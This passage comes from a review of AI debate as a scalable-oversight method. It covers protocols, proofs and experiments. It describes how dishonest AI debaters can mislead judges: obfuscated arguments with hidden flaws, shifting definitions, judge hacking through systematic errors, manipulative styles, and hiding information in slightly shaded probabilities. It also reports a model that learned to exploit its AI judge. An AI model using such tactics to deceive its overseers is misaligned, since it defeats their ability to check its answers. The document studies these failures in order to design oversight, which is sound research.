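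The judge was much more accurate when the debaters had to commit to an answer in advance. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch halfway through to a lie that fitted the revealed pixels better. The honest debater had to rule out nine alternatives with two or three pixels. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, accuracy without commitment was 51.0%, hardly better than with random pixels. If the liar had to commit to an 8, for example, the honest debater could concentrate on pixels that fitted the true digit and not an 8.

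The experiment measured the judge's verdicts, not how strongly each pixel supported a conclusion. All the pixels were genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show, and the judge had been trained on random pixels, not to allow for selective ones. Adding an opponent who also selected pixels turned out to be a good remedy. But the judge had no attachment to a particular answer and couldn't be swayed by confident language, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reply works on a person who has already been persuaded.

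### A judge who updates correctly but runs out of patience

In Kovařík and Carey's model, a long enough debate leads to the truth because the honest debater can reveal every relevant fact without help, and the opponent cannot hide a fact once it is revealed. If the debate is even slightly too short, the outcome may depend on who speaks last.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether an odd number of three switches are on, knowing only that each has a 10% chance of being on. All three are on, so the correct answer is yes. The judge starts by giving yes a 24% chance. Seeing one switch that is on raises this to 82%, because the other two are probably off. Seeing a second lowers it to 10%, and seeing the third raises it to 100%, so the judge changes sides three times even though every update is correct.

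If each debater can reveal three facts, the honest debater shows all three switches and wins. If each can reveal only one fact, which may be irrelevant, the result depends on who speaks first. When the honest debater speaks second, the judge ends up giving the right answer a probability of 82% and chooses it. When the honest debater speaks first and shows a switch, the opponent shows another and that probability falls to 10%. The honest debater does better to reveal something irrelevant, but the probability then stays at 24% and the judge is still wrong.

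Kovařík and Carey suggest a check based on this effect. If reversing the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The check can't catch every failure, since a judge may be wrong in both orders.

Short debates bring the judge closer to the truth when a few facts matter much more than the rest. In another version of the model, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, and each argument reveals one more binary digit of one fact. If the first fact can change the answer by at most 50 percentage points, the second by at most 25, and so on, an honest debater with 15 arguments can bring the judge within about 11 points of the truth, whatever the opponent reveals. The honest debater should use most of the arguments on the first few facts.

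All these results assume that the judge's starting beliefs match how the world usually is. Kovařík and Carey leave biased starting beliefs to future work, but warn that the worst cases in their model might become the norm if the judge is biased.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theory would be of little use if the honest debater needed unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe protocols in which the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power while using only polynomial time, and not much more than it would take to solve the problem. The judge does far less work than either debater, and the number of human judgements can stay fixed as the task gets longer.

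In the simplest version, one debater does the whole task and writes down every step. The other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers. Lying is harder if the copies can't coordinate their stories.

People often disagree about whether a step is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for uncertain judgements. Their example is a literature review on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with instructions to leave out any clearly flawed study. For each study, the first debater states the probability that a person would call it flawed. Suppose it says 75% for one study and the second debater objects. Human raters look at that study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough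 to 75%.

How close it has to be depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. The paper measures this sensitivity with a constant, K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K points. For K = 1, the published protocol allows an error of only 1 in 600 and requires about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. The authors probably chose these constants to make the proof simple, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements. But a fixed number of judgements can still be very large, and this one grows with the square of K.

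The protocol requires the honest debater to predict accurately how people would judge any step, and to be able to set out its reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first requirement may overestimate what AI systems can do. The second excludes problems whose solutions have no explanation short enough for people to check.

A debater who wins with accurate reports still has some freedom to influence the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who shades each reported probability slightly, staying within the permitted error. The debater can still win, and the pattern of small deviations can reveal information about a different question. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues measure the information in the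 transcript, which need not change what a human judge believes. Their result does show that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the debater conveyed nothing else.

### If the judge is only partly convinced

In the prime-counting debate, the judge's confidence in the refutation carries over fully to the answer. Both debaters accept the other counts, so if 9 is not prime, there are six primes, not seven. A judge who is only 70% sure that 9 is not prime will still rule for Bob.

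The view that lies lose when they are challenged is less robust if the judge has to work out what the refutation means for the original question. If a judge has a 90% chance of correctly carrying the refutation from each level of the argument to the one above, the chance of carrying it correctly through four levels is 66%, and through twenty levels 12%. The rule that a single flawed argument loses the debate would avoid this problem, but it suits chains of reasoning better than collections of clues.

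Irving and colleagues say that judges may find this rule unintuitive, in which case they would need explicit instructions. In their example, Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. Alice shows that the weaker point is misleading, but the judge may still believe Bob because of the first.

A strong prior belief can also outweigh a sound refutation. A judge who starts out 90% confident in a false claim, and gives a decisive reply a likelihood ratio of only 5 against it, still ends up 64% confident in it, so the honest debater loses despite having a winning reply in the game tree. Irving and colleagues discuss this danger as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They think debate will work if judges are above some threshold of ability, and say it is an open question whether people are.

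Rare mistakes by the judge can matter a lot because the debaters choose where the debate ends. Suppose the judge can correctly classify every number up to 100 except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. There are 25 primes in this range, but Alice can claim 26 by including 91. If Bob narrows the dispute to 91, the judge will agree with Alice and accept the wrong count, despite being right about 99% of the numbers. A similar mistake can hurt an honest Alice, since Bob can steer the debate towards a prime that the judge wrongly rejects.

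If the judge's mistakes are random, repetition helps. Doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human judgements guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, but a majority verdict over about 70 independent debates would raise this to roughly 95%. Repetition would not correct a judge who always believes that 91 is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether their guarantees can hold when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats noise and systematic error as separate problems, and says that taking enough samples can deal with the noise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to work.

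Training may also fail to find a winning honest strategy, even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn from its verdicts. In one of their examples, the debater who should object never exposes a certain wrong answer, and there is a one in four chance that the pair keeps giving that answer forever. This happens even though the judge is perfect and both debaters meet a standard worst-case definition of good play.

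Errors by the judge make learning harder still. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that a good learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k times d, so on a hard problem each wrong verdict may lead to many wrong answers. They contrast this with ordinary online learning, where the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong feedback. We can't infer from these worst cases how often real training would go this badly.

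Irving and colleagues were also unsure whether people could follow the debates. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might reduce it to a single inference, such as "forgetful functors are unique", whose terms mean nothing to the judge. Someone with basic mathematical training could perhaps still check that a conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. In other fields, experts rely on concepts that nobody knows how to turn into such mechanical steps. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a debate of 100 and still lose track of the whole.

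One proposed test is to ask judges for their opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working. A judge whose opinion has settled may still be wrong.

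## The view that a hidden flaw can survive the debate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess, and a bad guess would lead the judge to a true claim. A dishonest debater who creates this situation can win even though the judge makes no mistake.

### Debates about physics at OpenAI

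Researchers at OpenAI came across this problem while testing debate on people in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates in which two people who understood a physics question argued for different answers before a judge who found it confusing. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water.)

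The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They chose this threshold because they were looking for a systematic advantage for honesty, not a small average gain. In their first debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked. These debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

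A flaw could survive partly because the dishonest debater evaded questions about it. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges found it hard to track which objections each side had answered, and the dishonest debater could often steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

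Dishonest debaters also gained by choosing how to break the problem down. They could make only true claims but place them in a misleading framework that led to the wrong answer. This seems to be partial transfer, in which judges rightly accepted the premises but overestimated how far they supported the conclusion. That is an inference, since the team studied verdicts rather than how far judges accepted each premise. The tactic worked best when the dishonest debater made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it.

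The team therefore gave debates a fixed structure. Both debaters simultaneously present a case of two to four short claims, then object to parts of each other's case. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the debate mainly on the last round. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) adds a remedy for true claims that mislead when taken together. Each round also includes the question of which answer is better given all the claims made in that round. The honest debater can concede every claim and make this question the topic of the next round. They can then attack the step from premises to conclusion, although the judge still has to understand the attack.

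### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

Breaking debates into small claims made ambiguity a bigger problem, because debaters had only 250 characters to explain unfamiliar concepts. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever half of the argument the honest debater challenged by choosing the meaning that made that half true.

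The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this took a lot of space and didn't work reliably. Judges couldn't just rule against ambiguous debaters, because honest debaters were inevitably ambiguous too.

The team's main remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient definition. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

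Developers can't copy a person the way they can copy an AI system, so the human debaters agreed to go back and replay part of the debate if an answer surprised the opponent. This depended on good faith. In complexity theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially longer than the question. Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice, but this was an impression from debates run mostly within the team, and they did not measure a gain in accuracy.

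### A flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to commit to one argument, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw in it. Beth Barnes ran into this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. The honest side knew that the distances must be equal without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step.

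Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Some encryption relies on how hard it is to factor such numbers.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to argue that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the argument proceeds as follows.

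1. If the number isn't prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater picks a point X in this range so that, as far as either debater knows, the factor is equally likely to be above or below it.
2. The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims is false.
3. The honest debater has to challenge one of them. The primality test gives no hint about which is false, so the honest debater guesses.
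4. The dishonest debater splits the disputed range again in the same way. Once the honest debater has guessed wrong, every later claim is true.

Splitting the range in half 20 times divides it into about a million parts, and the dishonest debater's claim is false for only one of them. An honest debater who guesses which half to follow at each split will reach that part in about one debate in a million. In all the others, the judge checks a true claim and rules for the dishonest debater.

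This argument is deductively valid, because if no part of the range contains a factor, the number must be prime. Its flaw is a false premise. Each premise on its own should be rated about 99.9999% acceptable, but the premises together should be rated zero, because one of them is certain to be false. A judge who multiplied the probabilities as if they were independent would get 37%.

The trick also works outside number theory. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose any statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each of them again using another such statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

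The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. After doing this enough times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build an argument with a hidden flaw for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence is worked examples, not a rate of dishonest wins, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. They were less sure how much the tactic adds in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already has easier options such as changing the subject.

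### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

A judge who distrusts every long argument that fails if a single step is wrong will also distrust many honest arguments. For example, to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime, the honest debater has to prove that the primality test works, which also takes many steps. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these steps must be wrong without saying which, just as the honest debater does about the dishonest argument. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will almost always find them correct.

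In this example the judge could probably still tell the two arguments apart. An error in a proof about primality tests should be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so failing to find an error is better evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano say that the physics arguments were harder to distinguish. When they partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

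Honest arguments become this long because experts rely on concepts and instincts that a layperson doesn't have. An expert might see the answer quickly, but has to write the argument without those shortcuts so that a layperson can check it.

Recursive debate was supposed to let people judge long arguments without checking every step, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why hidden flaws remove that benefit. If an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. If the opponent can point to the faulty step, the debaters need to write out only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain it. Otherwise, someone may have to check all million.

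The same post considers letting the opponent test whether the dishonest debater could know what it claims. In the example with primes, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no when the opponent knows the answer is yes, it is claiming knowledge it doesn't have. But this works only if the opponent can make realistic test questions with known answers, and the post describes a problem in cryptography where this is computationally hard. The copy could also answer "I don't know", and the researchers had no general way to show that the test question was as hard as the one in the debate.

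Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a debate only if random checking would find a flaw. It would if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion false. Later protocols use robust arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw, only to express reasonable uncertainty about where it might be. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works like this:

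1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
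5. Alice chooses a subclaim and they repeat the process. In the last round, a human answers the remaining question, and the payoff depends on the gap between that answer and Bob's probability.

Suppose a claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of 30%, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for her subclaims imply 80%, she gains 0.5. If they still imply 30%, she gains nothing yet, but at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, and she can pursue that subclaim. Each round has more weight than the last, so when Bob's error is exposed, Alice gains more than she could have lost in all the earlier rounds. She can also get a small reward at the start, which is more likely the closer Bob's first probability is to her answer.

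Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob can give the main claim 0% and each subclaim 99%, and add that exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. The subclaim she chooses is almost certainly true, so Bob's probability for it is only one percentage point too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

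Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs only modestly more computing power than the prover if each round has few subclaims. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof shows that such an estimator exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build one. Its construction repeatedly compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

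### What stability demands

Bob can also use this defence dishonestly, as in the earlier example of a correct 100-step proof whose steps are each given a 99% chance of being right. If he also claims that exactly one step is wrong, the chance given to the whole proof falls from 37% to 0%. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a constant, ρ (rho). If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ times ε, however the errors are related. For the 100-step proof ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

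An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the debaters agree to go by the majority. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. The conclusion therefore deserves an acceptability of at least 80% when each subclaim deserves 95%.

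The original 2025 preprint's definition of stability led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits the change in each subclaim's overall probability rather than in its probability given the other subclaims.

An honest prover can win under these rules if she has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim. Her expected payoff is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is 1/256. A prover who always gives wrong answers gets close to zero against a good estimator. The gap is small, so detecting it in training takes many debates. The number of debates needed grows in proportion to ρ^d, which is 64 for three splits and about a million for ten.

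Barnes was not convinced that this solves the original problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she argued that the difficulty had always been to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate improves on this by accepting long arguments that are stable, but it still rejects the honest unstable arguments that worried Barnes.

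How much this matters depends on how many true answers have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability in science and law, where people often combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, but not in mathematical proofs. They suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

### A stronger guarantee for the same problems

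*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. At the last level, a human checks the remaining claim.

Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 papers support her view, and the majority decides. If her conclusion is false, at least ten of those 40 papers don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can win instead by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

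For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This sum is ρ, the same constant as before. In the example with 60 papers, each of the 40 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/10, so ρ is 4. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

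With three levels and ρ at 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Over about 190 debates, he would catch it with 95% probability. If each claim split into 60 subclaims, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 216,000 subclaims.

The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, each debater's honest strategy is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, while a good estimator's strategy may depend on which prover it faces. The paper argues that having a dominant strategy makes training more stable and tractable. Second, the guarantee holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate limits only how well a dishonest prover does on average, so some wrong answers may still earn a good payoff.

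Neither protocol helps when the honest argument is highly sensitive. For a conclusion that depends on 100 subclaims all being true, ρ is 100, so Bob's random choice saves no work compared with checking them all. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking the judge questions without using any knowledge of how the judge reaches the answers. Some classical proof systems get around such limits by using the internal workings of the computation that does the checking. The paper describes this as implausible for human judgement, because it would require something like reading the code of a person's mind.

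### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models with 1 billion parameters as both prover and estimator, and later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

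Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the stand-in judge's answers. They updated the prover every fifth batch, using reinforcement learning to reward it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and it hardly changed from the original model in its behaviour. The larger models did no better, although training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

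Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't reliably lead to good strategies when models learn by gradual updates. They regard the failure as structural, not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is weak, because they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy judging among the likely causes. Models that can't split a claim coherently are a poor test of a protocol that depends on good splits. The training also departed from the published rules by teaching the estimator from the stand-in judge's labels on subclaims instead of from the debate's payoffs.

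The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they acknowledge that their debates were too shallow for many of the cases where obfuscation would arise. The experiment does show that small models don't learn the protocol easily, but it is still unknown whether much stronger models would learn it.

### What the guarantees assume about the judge

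Both protocols limit how far small uncertainties in subclaims can add up to a large error in the conclusion, but not errors by the human judge, whose last-round answers the proofs treat as correct. If judges consistently accept a certain kind of flawed study, an honest debater who challenges such a study will lose. Irving acknowledges that systematic human bias can make the outcome unsafe even if training works as intended.

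Occasional random errors by the judge also matter more than one would expect from the proofs. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice never loses under the rules of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, so a single loss in 190 debates is enough to reject her answer. If the judge makes a random error in 1% of debates, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190. The rules could allow a few losses, since a dishonest Alice would lose about 2.5% of the time in the worst case and an honest one only 1%, but telling these rates apart would take many more debates.

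The protocols also assume that everyone agrees on how the subclaims determine the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires a rule for this that people can easily verify, and allows the rule to reject splits that are hard to check. But people might approve a bad rule. In the backup example, suppose they accept that a backup succeeded if the log has an entry for it. The argument then has one subclaim, that the entry exists, and ρ is 1, which makes it about as stable as an argument can be. Bob can't object that it is too sensitive, and the judge will find the entry in the log, so Alice wins every time even though the backup failed.

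## The view that predictable judging errors decide who wins

A judge who takes a log entry as proof that a backup succeeded will make the same mistake in every debate about backups, and a debater who notices this can win all of them. If judges have many such weaknesses, debaters trained to win may learn to steer debates towards them, and the outcomes will then depend more on the judge's errors than on who is right.

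Random judging errors are much less dangerous than systematic ones. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad arguments, and a dishonest debater has 50 bad arguments to choose from. If the errors are random, like lapses of attention, every argument has the same 5% chance of working, so the debater gains nothing by choosing carefully. Repeating the debate also averages such errors out. If the errors are systematic, the judge always accepts certain bad arguments and always rejects the rest. If each of the 50 independently has a 5% chance of being one the judge accepts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them works every time, and the debater can learn which one from earlier verdicts. The average error rate is 5% in both cases, so measuring it doesn't reveal whether a debater can exploit the judge in this way.

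Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. They expect optimisation to concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also expect many of these mistakes to differ from human ones, so a reviewer's experience with human work may not help.

Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out such errors. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained only to please an AI judge learned to exploit the judge, and that debate reduced this exploitation. The errors that matter most in debate are therefore the ones a judge keeps making after the honest debater has explained them.

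### One error at the bottom of the tree

In recursive debate, the judge checks only the last claim in dispute, so a single error there can reverse the verdict on the original claim. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a bridge is safe to reopen. At each level, the dishonest debater splits the disputed claim in two, and the honest debater disputes the false half.

- The bridge is safe to reopen (false).
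  - The deck can carry normal traffic (true).
  - The supports are sound (false).
    - The supports have no visible cracks (true).
    - No support was overloaded last year (false).
      - The average load on each support was below its limit (true).
      - If the average load was below the limit, no support was overloaded (false).

The honest debater makes the right choice every time, but a judge who confuses an average with a maximum still accepts the last claim. Because the honest debater has conceded the other claims, the judge then concludes that no support was overloaded, the supports are sound and the bridge is safe. Each step up the tree is a valid deduction, so the judge accepts the claim at the top as fully as the last claim, which they wrongly accepted.

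The honest debater can still explain the mistake. For example, they can point out that a support that carries half its limit for eleven months and three times its limit for one month has an average load of only 71% of the limit. Many judges would understand this and change their minds, in which case the error does no harm. But the dishonest debater chooses how to split the claims, and can try other splits in other debates until one leads to a mistake that an explanation doesn't fix.

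Researchers call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues say solutions are urgently needed and argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk. Only experiments can show how often real judges make errors that persist after a good reply.

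### Why a low error rate may not be enough

Irving considers how debate could work if people answer only a small fraction of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. In his proposal, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may pick a set of questions, up to an agreed fraction of the total, and replace the judge's answers with his own. Alice can therefore win only if her argument would hold up no matter which questions, up to that fraction, the judge got wrong. In the bridge debate, Bob could pick the questions about averages and change the judge's "yes" to "no", and the false claim would lose.

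Bob can do the same to a true claim. A commenter on Irving's post worries that Bob could pick the few questions a claim depends on, since these will be a tiny fraction of all questions. If so, Alice would have trouble defending anything she couldn't prove without the judge's help. As in prover-estimator debate, safety means rejecting true claims whose support is too fragile.

A harder problem is to say which questions the fraction refers to. Suppose people are wrong about one in 1,000 of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters might steer nearly every debate towards that thousandth, perhaps by asking strange questions that people would never otherwise meet. The judge would then be wrong in nearly every debate despite an ordinary error rate of 0.1%. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters put to the judge, but would still need to find out how often the judge gets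 them wrong. One reply to the post suggests having larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of those questions again, which would help only where the larger team doesn't share the judge's mistake.

### Calls to study the judge

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that machine learning research alone could not show whether people are good enough judges. They described debate as an amplifier. It should make verdicts less biased than judges' first impressions if judges correct a bias once someone points it out, but it could make verdicts worse if judges welcome whatever confirms the bias, because a debater's best strategy would then be to appeal to it. They called the idea of a threshold of judging ability only an intuition, and noted that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them.

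Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play all three roles. They had already tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, even the layperson who was present chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know about it. They then held another debate in which a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read it identified the honest debater. The two debates used different questions, so they can't show that interaction changed the result. But the first shows that an honest debater with a good reply can still lose if they don't know what the judge is thinking.

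Irving and Askell stressed that experiments need debaters who try hard to win. With debaters picked at random, the honest side might win only because nobody had practised lying. People may also lie reluctantly or badly, and their tone of voice or slower answers may give them away. An AI system might have none of these weaknesses. Success with human debaters is therefore weaker evidence for debate than failure is against it.

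They also asked whether researchers could identify good judges, whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals. If people turn out to be unreliable on some kinds of question, developers could also train AI systems not to claim answers to those questions.

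Many of these questions are still on the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda traces systematic error to causes such as limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It asks whether training should give more weight to judgments that people make confidently, whether more time to reflect helps, and whether people rely too much or too little on AI assistants. It also asks whether a non-expert can tell how far to trust an expert AI from its tone and confidence. Such cues would stop being useful once debaters learned to imitate them.

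AISI also wants researchers to run the newer debate protocols with people, and notes that recent human experiments have not used cross-examination. Another proposed experiment would test whether small changes to a debate's inputs change the outcome a lot.

*Can we trust the judge* suggests using signal detection theory to describe judges' errors more precisely. The theory distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones and a general tendency to say yes or no. Suppose one judge accepts 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, while another accepts every true claim and half the false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, both are right 75% of the time, but a dishonest debater would succeed twice as often with the second judge.

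### A direct test with detective stories

Liu and colleagues measured the 8.6-point effect of manipulative styles in a test of whether debaters can exploit judging errors by changing how they argue. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers of the original story had suspected. AI models wrote the debates, with instructions to use only facts from the story. Each side described the case, made its accusation, and then answered the other side.

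For each story, Liu and colleagues prepared one plain debate and 16 altered versions. Each altered version applied one of four styles to either the right or the wrong side, with two versions of each combination, for a total of 68 debates across all stories. They paid 400 people to judge one debate each without reading the story, and offered a bonus for identifying the culprit. They excluded 29 people for reading implausibly fast and two for failing a question about the story, which left 369.

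The main analysis asks how the chance of choosing side A, the side that speaks first, depends on who uses the manipulative style. It fits the model

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

where X is 1 if side A uses the style, −1 if side B does, and 0 in a plain debate. The fitted values are α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. Converted to probabilities, the model gives side A a 69.3% chance when it uses the style and 52.0% when its opponent does. The 8.6-point shift is half the difference between these. Halving makes sense because moving the style from B to A both removes B's advantage and gives one to A.

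| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the reference point | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

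No single style had a statistically significant effect, and there was no evidence that the effects differed between styles. Only about 75 people judged each style, so the intervals are wide. The experiment supports the claim that such styles move judges on average, but not the claim that jargon or any other particular style does.

Verbosity is also an odd case, because the longer argument contained a second real reason from the story. A judge who gives that reason some weight is responding to evidence, so part of the 11.1 points may be legitimate. The other three styles average about 7.8 points, so the overall result doesn't seem to come from verbosity alone.

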